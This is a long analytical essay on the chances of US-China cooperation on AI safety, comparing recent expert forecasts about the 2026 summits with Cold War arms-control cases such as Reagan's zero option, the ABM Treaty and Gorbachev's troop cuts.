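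Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that each country needs confidence that the other is constrained, but thinks a pact could provide it through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. This addresses half of Sacks's argument, but someone still has to find out whether a warning sign has appeared in a rival's data centre, which Sacks claims nobody can do.

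His argument is much weaker against the lower levels of commitment. If China joins an alert channel and then fails to report an accident, the United States is roughly as well off as it would have been without the channel. Sacks seems to accept something like this. In May he said that talks with China were worth exploring, although he expected the results to be "a little bit limited", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. His September remarks are mainly about what Washington should do, and he advises the president, so they are probably better evidence about American willingness than about Chinese.

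### The case for narrow cooperation

Analysts who expect some cooperation mostly share the sceptics' view of trust. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls trust between the two governments "both unrealistic and unnecessary" and says that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably not possible for now. He argues that an AI disaster in one country could harm the other, so each government gains if its rival's developers get better at safety. He also argues that if neither knows what the other is doing, each will assume the worst and hurry. Both therefore have a selfish reason to exchange warnings and testing methods, even if neither has to do anything in return. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel".

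The exchange carries some risk, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Singer would withhold specialist knowledge in fields like biology and the methods testers use to extract sensitive data from models.

MacCarthy and Schonander want similarly modest talks, modeled on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They think each government already wanted humans in control of nuclear weapons and that the two negotiated only about when and how to say so. If they are right, the statement is poor evidence that either government would give something up. McGuire, on the opposite side of the debate, reaches a similar conclusion, writing that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one" among military uses of AI.

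The best objection to this kind of cooperation is that it may achieve nothing. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, set out the hawks' case in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September before rejecting their conclusion. Both governments may want to talk without acting, either to pad out a thin summit statement or to look responsible. They may also mean different things by "secure and controllable" AI, since the phrase can refer to protecting users or to protecting domestic technology from foreigners. And calls on an established channel can go unanswered, as happened during the 2023 spy balloon incident, when the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the military hotline and the Chinese side didn't connect the call.

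Sheehan answers that a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he admits that this doesn't guarantee action. His answer concerns the value of talks and leaves open how likely a government is to go further. Kimmel answers that grievances like export controls already have their own forums, and that shared risks remain to be discussed once these grievances are set aside. This seems right, but it assumes that Beijing will agree to set them aside.

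### Doubts about Washington

Chinese commentators have their own version of the sceptics' argument. They reason that Washington has used "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, so "AI safety" may be the next excuse. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Before the September summit, the account also said that "substantive discussions" could take place only after the United States showed that safety rules bind its own companies equally, according to Associated Press.

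American proposals have drawn criticism in China. In a September essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on its chip purchases. China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and Global Times called the proposals a "Cold War playbook". The Fudan analysts noted that Bessent wanted to put American values into AI models and spread them around the world, and read this as an attempt to set the rules for everyone.

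Some Chinese commentary is friendlier. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said in September that the two governments should build up their dialogue on AI. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes the two countries as starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. Only days after the Yuyuan Tantian post, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, although Washington hadn't publicly met the condition. Either the condition was a bargaining position or "substantive discussions" meant something more ambitious. Either way, a forecaster who treated the post as a refusal would have been wrong.

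American and Chinese analysts disagree most directly about chips. McGuire, Singer, Sheehan and the Brookings authors regard export controls as a distraction and want them kept out of the safety talks. The Fudan analysts call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". They object that even when Washington approves chips for sale, it takes a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raises Chinese fears of tampering.

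New chip curbs in November included limits on Chinese customers' use of overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI safety. If chips were decisive for Beijing, the curbs should have hurt the meeting. But this one case shows only that chip restrictions needn't stop the two sides talking. China might well demand chips in return for accepting limits on AI.

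Trump has repeatedly spoken against constraints on AI. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and explained, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Interfax-Ukraine reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist" regulation of AI or anything else that might restrain it. That same week, however, he promised joint guardrails with Xi.

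These remarks can be reconciled, since a deal between two countries isn't global regulation, but they suggest a low probability for limits of any kind. They have been a poor guide to lower levels of cooperation, since Trump made the comment about brakes just after agreeing to the incident channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

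Congress is divided, but not along party lines. Semafor asked senators about the planned talks in May. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

### Kimmel's poll

As a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, Kimmel also polled two groups of experts about the coming dialogue. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the second was six people involved in AI safety and Track II dialogues. He found the officials through professional contacts and the second group through contacts and referrals.

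Each person rated twelve possible topics for the dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could lead to meaningful progress on the topic) and once for value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI). Kimmel took the topics from an existing paper on promising subjects for US-China talks and from news coverage of the May announcement.

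Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable. They differed on whether it would work. Among the former officials, only two of the twelve topics came out above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic, and also thought the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas led:

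- the risk that current or near-future models help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

The poll is a useful summary of what some experienced people think, and the gap between the groups shows the risk of consulting only one of them. But thirteen people is a tiny sample. If one of the seven officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by about 0.29 points. If a rating of 1 stands for 0% and 5 for 100%, that's a shift of about 7 percentage points, which could easily move a topic across the 50% line. A larger sample recruited in the same way could still be biased, since people who know Kimmel may differ from other experts in ways that no margin of error captures.

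A feasibility rating of 50% also isn't a 50% probability. "Meaningful progress" has no resolution criteria or deadline, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for either group or tell from the poll which group is right. The former officials may be pessimistic because they know how these talks go, or because they mainly remember the failures. People who keep attending unofficial dialogues presumably think dialogue is worthwhile. One group consisted entirely of former American officials, and neither was chosen to represent the Chinese government, so the results are at best indirect evidence about what Beijing would accept.

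### Predictions before the May and September summits

Several analysts said what they expected from the 2026 summits, but many of these forecasts were too vague to score. Shambaugh (2026), in *Low Expectations for the Trump-Xi Summit in Washington*, thought the September meeting might produce few concrete breakthroughs, but didn't say how many would count as few. In Arab News' *Trump to host Xi amid pomp, low expectations*, Jonathan Czin of Brookings said he didn't "expect much to come out of this". The headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. Both that headline and Singer's remark in May that this time "could be different" fit any outcome.

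Others were specific enough to compare with events, at least roughly. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes one that an unnamed former Trump administration official gave in Politico.

| Who and when | Prediction | Level of commitment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, before the May summit | China extremely unlikely to accept meaningful constraints | Limits | Right so far: both governments have confirmed none |
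| David Sacks, 11 May | The two could agree on new cyber standards that week | Shared statement or limits | They announced none, but "could" allows for that |
| MacCarthy and Schonander, 14 July | A crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too much to hope for in the next phase | Alert channel and limits | Half right: a channel, but no red lines |
| Sheehan, 23 July | Binding agreements with real teeth probably not possible now | Limits | Right so far |
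| Wang Dong of Peking University, mid-September | Major deals on AI "politically out of reach for now" | Probably limits | Right, if the channel isn't "major" |
| Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, 17 September | A formal agreement or consensus "may be near impossible" | Unclear | Wrong if matching texts count, right if only a treaty does |
| Former Trump official, 23 September | "There isn't a deal to be had on AI" | Unclear | Wrong if the channel counts |

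The sceptics' predictions about limits have held up well. Seven months after McGuire wrote, neither government has publicly accepted a limit that the other confirms. The only doubtful case is Shenzhen. McGuire thought nuclear weapons were the only military capability where the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent's account of the understanding on major military operations is accurate, McGuire was wrong, but China hasn't confirmed that account.

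The optimists were right to expect talks, which both governments agreed to in May, but they hadn't predicted much more than that. Samm Sacks, for instance, thought the two presidents only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

Most of these analysts either missed the remaining step, the alert channel, or didn't address it. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, came fairly close by suggesting that the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism, though he wanted it to include agreed red lines. Kyle Chan had hoped that the May summit would lead to official channels on AI risks, nonbinding safety guidelines and some sharing of information about incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. But he was recommending these steps, not forecasting them.

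The former Trump official's prediction is the most striking, because it appeared three days after Bessent publicly described the American offer of a notification mechanism. China accepted the offer within the week. The official may have been talking about a grand bargain, the subject of the Politico report. In that case the prediction was correct but irrelevant to whether China would accept the mechanism.

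None of these predictions came with a probability, and they are a small selection of what people said, chosen largely by journalists. A success rate computed from them wouldn't be a reliable guide to the next summit. They also cover only a few months, which is too short to tell whether the sceptics are right that China won't accept limits or whether nobody has yet made an offer that would test that claim.

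## Offers that experts expected a rival to refuse, and that were accepted

American and Soviet negotiations over nuclear weapons provide a much longer record, covering decades, and historians can now read what officials privately expected before the other side answered. The clearest mistake concerns the "zero option", which Ronald Reagan offered Moscow in 1981. Most of the American officials who worked on it expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse at first, but in 1987 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that went further than the original offer.

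### The zero option

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit almost any target in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to base 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and, in the meantime, to seek an agreement limiting such weapons on both sides. On 18 November 1981, shortly before talks opened in Geneva, Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if Moscow dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. Moscow would have been giving up missiles it had already deployed in exchange for the cancellation of a planned deployment.

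Eight days before the speech, the head of the CIA's arms control staff sent the agency's director a memo, *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981). It reported that officials generally agreed there was "no conceivable INF agreement" that was both negotiable with the Soviets and in the American interest. (INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces.) The official paper for the meeting left this out. The staff head concluded that the political aims mattered most: keeping European governments behind the deployment, and convincing the public that Soviet intransigence was preventing arms control. The staff head also thought that a well-designed zero deal would leave the United States in a better military position than before the SS-20. Together, these views implied that Moscow would refuse such a deal.

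Officials disagreed about whether to make an offer they expected to fail, as the historian Ronald Granieri describes in *The INF Treaty of 1987*, edited by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021). The Pentagon wanted to propose only zero missiles. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to propose the lowest equal number, with zero as the preferred result. In October 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called for "a bold plan, sweeping in nature, to capture world opinion". Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that zero couldn't be a basis for negotiation, but he lost the argument.

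Mclean (1992), in *Tainted Victory*, a National War College paper, concludes that the Pentagon's supporters of the zero option "never expected or wanted the Soviets to accept it". The paper also quotes Haig's memoirs, in which he wrote that the offer's fatal flaw was "that it was not negotiable", and that he had warned Reagan that the president would have to modify it within the year. Richard Burt, who ran INF policy at the State Department, considered the whole negotiation "a sham", but one needed to hold NATO together. Both men's remarks appeared in books published in 1984, three years before the treaty, so neither was revising his views to fit the outcome.

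Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option, had another reason to like it. According to the CIA memo, he believed the allies would never accept the American missiles on their soil, and that deploying them made little military sense anyway. In his view, the United States was offering to give up missiles it would probably never deploy there.

Reagan's own expectations are harder to establish. Granieri argues that Reagan sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and was willing to wait a long time for the right deal. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's later national security adviser, gave a more tactical explanation. History News Network quotes him as saying that the most plausible way to defend the deployment in public was to offer to do without it. Both accounts could easily be true, since Reagan could have wanted a deal while his staff wanted the publicity.

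Observers outside the government expected refusal for much the same reasons. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, from early 1983, called the zero option "simply nonnegotiable". The Soviet Union had spent billions of rubles on the SS-20, and its generals disliked scrapping even antique weapons under agreements made by diplomats. Time also doubted that Moscow would give up these missiles to stop an American deployment that protests in Western Europe might prevent anyway. Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, had said in November 1982, "Let no one expect unilateral disarmament from us. We are not naive people."

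For the first few years, the sceptics were right. In the summer of 1982 the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have kept 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would have given up the Pershing II, the faster of its two planned missiles. Both governments rejected it. In March 1983 Reagan offered to accept equal numbers above zero, so the timing of Haig's warning was off by only a few months. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany that November, the Soviet delegation walked out, and the talks didn't resume until March 1985.

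### How Moscow came to accept it

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader the same month. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, beginning with the medium-range missiles in Europe. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, also writing in Gassert and colleagues, trace this plan to the Soviet General Staff. The officers who drafted it apparently thought there was almost no chance that Washington would agree, but they expected it to provide a strong negotiating position and good propaganda. Much like the Pentagon officials of 1981, they had written an offer that they expected the rival to refuse, and the two offers overlapped on missiles in Europe.

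At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles in Europe, with each side allowed 100 weapons elsewhere. He also stopped insisting that British and French missiles count towards the American total, which had been one of the hardest issues in the talks. But he made these concessions depend on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987, and in July he agreed to eliminate the missiles in Asia as well. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, six years and three weeks after Reagan's speech.

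The condition about missile defence would have misled anyone who revised a forecast after each Soviet statement. Maynard Glitman, who led the American INF team after 1985, describes the changes in an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired American diplomats. Gorbachev separated the INF negotiations from missile defence in 1985, linked them again in January 1986, separated them in February, linked them at Reykjavik, and finally separated them in 1987. Glitman says he expected them to end up separate because blocking a popular treaty would do too much political damage. His reasoning was sound, but he gave this account after the event, so it doesn't count as a scored forecast.

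The treaty covered more than Reagan had asked for in 1981. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1981 the CIA memo had advised against demanding that Moscow scrap the SS-12/22, a shorter-range missile, because neither the allies nor the critics would see that as a serious proposal. The Soviet Union destroyed 718 of these missiles under the treaty, so the most extreme position in Washington was the closest to the result on that point.

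Many of the reasons for expecting refusal had stopped being true by then:

| Reason to expect refusal | Situation by 1987 |
|---|---|
| Moscow would trade real missiles for planned ones | The United States had deployed its missiles and destroyed 846 under the treaty, against 1,846 Soviet ones |
| European governments might keep the American missiles out | They had let them in |
| Moscow wanted British and French missiles to count | It dropped this demand in 1986 |
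| The SS-20 was new and expensive | Still true |
| Soviet generals disliked scrapping weapons | Still true of some missiles, but Gorbachev overruled them |
| Moscow would never allow inspectors on its territory | It agreed to them in 1987 |

In one sense, the Soviet Union never accepted the 1981 offer. It refused to give up its missiles for nothing, and accepted a trade once the Americans had missiles to give up. Anyone resolving a forecasting question about this would have to decide whether "accepts the zero option" covers both the original offer and the later trade. The experts' reasoning was better than their conclusion, since some of the obstacles they identified were real but temporary.

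### The inspectors

The Soviets' acceptance of on-site inspection surprised the Americans even more than the missile cuts did. Thomas Graham, a member of the first INF delegation, recalls in ADST's interviews that Washington had never before asked for such inspection in strategic arms talks, and that people thought it unattainable. Until then, most arms control had relied on satellites and other monitoring from outside.

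In the spring of 1987 Moscow agreed to inspections at any time and place. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes it as a proposal that the Soviets accepted, to the Americans' surprise. Savranskaya and Blanton describe it as a Soviet announcement that went well beyond what Washington would accept. But they agree that the two sides had switched roles. On 14 April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, more thorough inspections than the Americans were prepared for.

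By December, American negotiators were refusing inspections that the Soviets proposed. During the Washington summit, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, suggested on-site inspections to count the weapons on each side's bombers, as part of a separate treaty on long-range arms. Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that."

A government can easily demand inspections while it is sure the rival will refuse. If the rival accepts, the government has to decide whether it wants foreign inspectors in its own factories. The same thing happened with the missiles. Officials had spent six years estimating Moscow's willingness to agree and had given less thought to their own side's. Mclean quotes an American delegate who remembered dismay in parts of NATO when Gorbachev began accepting allied demands. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger criticised the treaty for removing nuclear weapons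 from Europe while leaving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

### Why Moscow changed its mind

The usual explanation in Washington is that the deployment worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option* tells the story this way, and Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, make a more careful version of the argument. They think that Moscow spent the first round of talks hoping that protesters would stop the American missiles. When that failed, it gradually dropped its demands and decided that it would rather lose all its own missiles than live with the new ones. Gorbachev's private remarks support this. Before Reykjavik he called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple", because it could reach Soviet targets within about 15 minutes. (William Burns, one of the authors, represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the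 first delegation, so he had some stake in the strategy's success.)

But the deployment began in November 1983 and immediately ended the talks. Neither of the two Soviet leaders who then faced the new missiles, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, accepted the zero option. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired and made Moscow less willing to compromise.

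Savranskaya and Blanton put more weight on a change in Soviet military thinking. Soviet doctrine for a war in Europe had called for advances of 150 kilometres a day. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 kilometres a day, and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. By the mid-1970s Soviet planners had realised that nuclear weapons in Europe would cancel out their advantage in conventional forces. If so, removing those weapons from both sides could help the Soviet Union, which makes it less surprising that the General Staff wrote the 1986 plan.

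This change can't explain the timing by itself, because it came before the zero option. Soviet planners had reached their conclusions under Leonid Brezhnev, whose government rejected the offer. Communist Party doctrine still required war plans that ended in victory, so the planners' doubts stayed inside the General Staff. American analysts could have seen hints of these doubts in reports from agents in the Warsaw Pact, but would have struggled to guess whether or when they would affect what Soviet diplomats were allowed to sign.

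Gorbachev went further than his generals wanted, and his own role is clearest there. At Reykjavik the military had accepted zero only as part of a package that limited missile defence. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser, urged Gorbachev to break up the package. He argued mainly that Reagan was weak after the Iran-Contra scandal and had less than two years left in office, so a larger deal on long-range weapons depended on signing something soon. The Politburo agreed the next day.

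In April Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a new missile that the Soviet military had tested only to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum range. He and his foreign minister kept Akhromeyev out of the room until they had made the concession. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". The following month a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Andropov and Chernenko seem unlikely to have done all this to save a treaty.

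Comparing the periods helps to separate the explanations:

| Period | Generals' doubts about nuclear war | American missiles in Europe | Gorbachev in power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | Yes | No | No | Refusal |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | Yes | Yes | No | No talks |
| March 1985 to December 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty |

The comparison suggests that neither the generals' doubts nor the American missiles were enough without Gorbachev, at least within the time available. It can't show whether he would have accepted zero if the American missiles had never arrived. He probably would have had less reason to, and Washington would have had nothing to trade. The periods also differ in other ways, since Reagan seemed more interested in an agreement during his second term and NATO had shown that it would hold together. The treaty also required fairly little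 of either side, because the missiles it banned made up only about 3 or 4% of the world's nuclear weapons.

The forecasting mistake was mostly about how long the refusal would last. An analyst who gave a 5% chance of acceptance in each year from 1982 to 1987 would have scored almost perfectly for five years and very badly in the sixth, for a respectable average Brier score of about 0.15. Those yearly chances combine to about 26% over six years (1 − 0.95^6), and a single forecast of 26% for the whole period would have scored about 0.54, which is poor. An analyst who took "not negotiable" to mean "never" and gave 1% for the whole period would have scored 0.98, which is much worse. Haig and the CIA's author didn't say how long they expected the refusal to last, so nobody can tell which of these mistakes they made.

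### Missile defence

The Soviet Union had already changed its position on a major arms-control offer once without a change of leader. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on defences against ballistic missiles. They argued that if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more. Kosygin rejected the proposal because he thought that defences saved lives and that the two countries should limit the weapons that killed people.

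On 26 May 1972 Brezhnev and Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Reaching agreement had taken four years and eleven months. Throughout that time Brezhnev led the Communist Party and Kosygin was premier. The American president had changed, but the United States had made the original offer.

In 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, while the United States had not yet decided to deploy one, so a limit on such defences would have mainly constrained the Soviets. The Johnson administration announced its own system that September. In June 1968, within days of a Senate vote to keep funding it, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. The timing suggests that the American system helped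 persuade Moscow, though Johnson had been pressing for talks all along.

The Soviet Union was also catching up in long-range missiles, and a country that has nearly caught up can use limits to protect what it has gained. Satellites could monitor large radars and launch sites, so neither government had to admit inspectors.

Glassboro shows that a rival's refusal may not last, but it isn't an example of a failed expert forecast. Kosygin accurately described his government's position at the time. An analyst who heard him and predicted no agreement within a year would have been right, though a prediction of no agreement within five years would have been wrong by about a month.

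### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks over two years. His announcement is a good test of experts' beliefs about what a rival would be willing to give up, although the cuts were unilateral and Moscow was not accepting an offer.

About a year earlier, Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, had predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to arms reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages". In the same memo, dated 24 November 1987 and published by the National Security Archive, he called Gorbachev's reforms a "breathing space" before a further growth in Soviet power. Gorbachev instead voluntarily gave up part of the Soviet lead in troops and tanks, the advantage that worried NATO most.

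The Archive calls Gates "almost completely wrong". That is fair about the arms reductions, but his "breathing space" prediction is harder to judge. It concerned what a reformed Soviet Union would eventually do with its strength, and the country collapsed in 1991 before anyone could find out.

Better information was available at the time. Moscow had proposed in June 1986 that both sides cut conventional forces in Europe by 25%, and Akhromeyev complained to visiting Americans in February 1987 that nobody had replied. Four days after Gates's memo, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau sent Shultz an assessment of what Gorbachev might do at the Washington summit. The Archive considers it generally accurate, although it missed his offer there on conventional forces. So two senior intelligence officials, looking at the same leader in the same week, produced quite different forecasts.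 The one closer to the diplomats did better, which is the opposite of what someone worried about wishful thinking would expect. (One pair of memos is far too little to generalise from.)

Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, gave a reason why good forecasts might have been rare. On the day of Gorbachev's speech, he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that if his office had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would cut 500,000 troops, people would have called it crazy. His analysts had already had trouble getting a hearing for a possible cut of 50,000 to 60,000.

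MacEachin had an interest in blaming the audience for his office's silence, and his testimony doesn't show that any analyst privately expected the larger number. But the mechanism he described is plausible. Analysts who wrongly predict a dramatic concession look gullible, while those who wrongly predict continuity have made the same mistake as many of their colleagues. If analysts therefore keep unusual forecasts to themselves, experts will look more unanimous in the written record than they were. The 1981 CIA memo has the same limitation, since anyone in the government who thought the zero option might succeed had little reason to dissent from the "consensus".

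Probabilities would have helped here, because an analyst could have given a very large cut a 5% chance without claiming that it would happen. Readers could have compared that with the chance of a smaller cut and prepared for both.

### Surprises that aren't failed forecasts

President John F. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons often appears in lists of bad predictions. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, he said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By the end of 1975, only six countries had tested a weapon, and Israel was widely believed to have an untested one. Even today there are nine nuclear states.

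But Kennedy was warning about what might happen "unless we are successful" in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer, and the Nonproliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Dozens of governments joined, though they could have refused and kept the option of building a bomb. If those agreements count as success, the condition in Kennedy's forecast was not met, and a forecasting platform would annul the forecast. If they had little to do with the outcome, he was badly wrong. Scoring the forecast therefore requires knowing why nuclear weapons spread slowly, which is still disputed.

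The warning was also about how many states would have nuclear weapons, not how any of them would answer an offer. At most, it shows that a well-informed president could overestimate how many governments would insist on having their own weapons.

China and Libya look like better examples, since each accepted restrictions that it had long resisted. China had denounced the Nonproliferation Treaty as a superpower scheme in the 1960s, but it joined in March 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which allowed it to keep its arsenal. After months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

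Both decisions surprised people, but counting them as failed forecasts would require dated predictions that experts made beforehand. China's hostility and Libya's record might have led somebody to predict refusal, but without such predictions it is too easy to assume afterwards that every expert was wrong. The cases still illustrate that governments can change position, even under the same leader, as Libya did under Gaddafi, who had ruled since 1969.

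### New terms and new leaders

That leaves three reversals whose starting point has a date, and only one is a clear case of experts predicting that a rival would refuse an offer it later accepted.

| Case | Earlier evidence | What happened | Interval | Leader of the government that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero option | Officials' consensus, November 1981 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 6 years | Changed three times |
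| Missile defence | Kosygin's refusal, June 1967 | ABM Treaty, May 1972 | 5 years | The same |
| Troop cuts | Gates's forecast, November 1987 | Unilateral cuts, December 1988 | 1 year | The same |

Before Moscow accepted either treaty, the United States had begun building the weapons it proposed to limit, so Moscow got something real in return for its own restraint. Both treaties also included a way of checking compliance that both governments could accept. It is therefore useful to list the reasons a rival is likely to refuse and ask which could disappear before the forecast's deadline. McGuire's case that China won't accept limits on AI depends partly on China being behind. That argument would weaken if Chinese developers caught up, as a similar argument about the Soviet Union may have around 1970. His other argument, that nobody could verify the limits, would be unaffected.

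The troop cuts don't fit this pattern. Gorbachev asked for no matching reduction, and the main thing that Gates misjudged was Gorbachev himself.

Only the zero option's acceptance depended on a change of leader during the forecast period. Andropov, Chernenko and Gorbachev each took office after Reagan made the offer, but only Gorbachev accepted it. A forecaster who sharply raised the probability after every succession would have been wrong twice before being right. Two of the three cases involve Gorbachev, so they are closer to two independent pieces of evidence than to three.

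These cases can't supply a base rate for expert error, because they include only offers that the rival eventually accepted. A base rate would also have to count offers that were refused, or accepted and then broken. But the cases suggest that a forecast's probability should depend heavily on how far ahead it looks. The question drafted earlier about AI incident notices closes in June 2027, when Trump and Xi will probably both still be in office and the terms on offer may not have changed much. The Metaculus questions about a US-China AI treaty run to 2030, a year after Trump's term ends. A sceptic could reasonably give a very low probability of verified limits by the first date and a noticeably higher one by the second, without expecting either government to become friendlier.

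## Offers that were refused or later broken, and what the whole record shows

Experts who expect a rival to refuse an offer are often right. The Soviet Union refused two well-known American proposals of the early Cold War, the Baruch Plan and Open Skies, as some of the proposals' sponsors had expected. China has turned down nuclear arms talks for years, much as most specialists predicted. In other cases Moscow, Pyongyang or Beijing accepted an offer and then, at least in Washington's view, broke the agreement.

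### Two early refusals

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards, and could send inspectors into any country. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

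Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks before working out controls. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could still block it in the Security Council, so the talks produced no agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

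Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch's plan drew, wrote in his memoirs that the promise of certain punishment was almost sure to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. He published them in 1969, so they are weaker evidence of what officials expected at the time than the CIA's memo on the zero option. But the refusal wasn't hard to foresee, because the 1946 plan asked Joseph Stalin to admit inspectors and abandon his bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified period. It's unclear whether gentler terms would have worked, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in the summer of 1945.

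President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. Under the plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower the same day that this was espionage. Eisenhower said in a later interview that his side had been sure the Soviets wouldn't accept, though hindsight may have shaped his account. From July 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet territory without permission.

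In March 1992, almost 37 years after Khrushchev refused the Open Skies proposal, members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact, including Russia, signed a treaty that allowed observation flights over each other's territory.

### China and nuclear arms talks

China's refusals are a closer parallel to limits on AI, because the same government is involved and it trails the United States in both nuclear weapons and AI. During Trump's first term, the United States asked China to join talks on a successor to New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. China said it would join only if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's size. A foreign ministry spokesman called the invitation "neither serious nor sincere", according to the Tanzanian newspaper Mwananchi.

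Trump tried again in his second term, saying on 25 August 2025 that he thought China would be willing to "denuclearise". Two days later Beijing called the idea unreasonable and unrealistic, Blackburn (2025) reported for Euronews. China gave a similar answer in February 2026, when New START expired. On 16 October the foreign ministry's Mao Ning again called the American demand unfair and unrealistic "at the current stage", according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The ministry's usual argument is that the arsenals aren't comparable. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites estimates for January 2026 of 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian.

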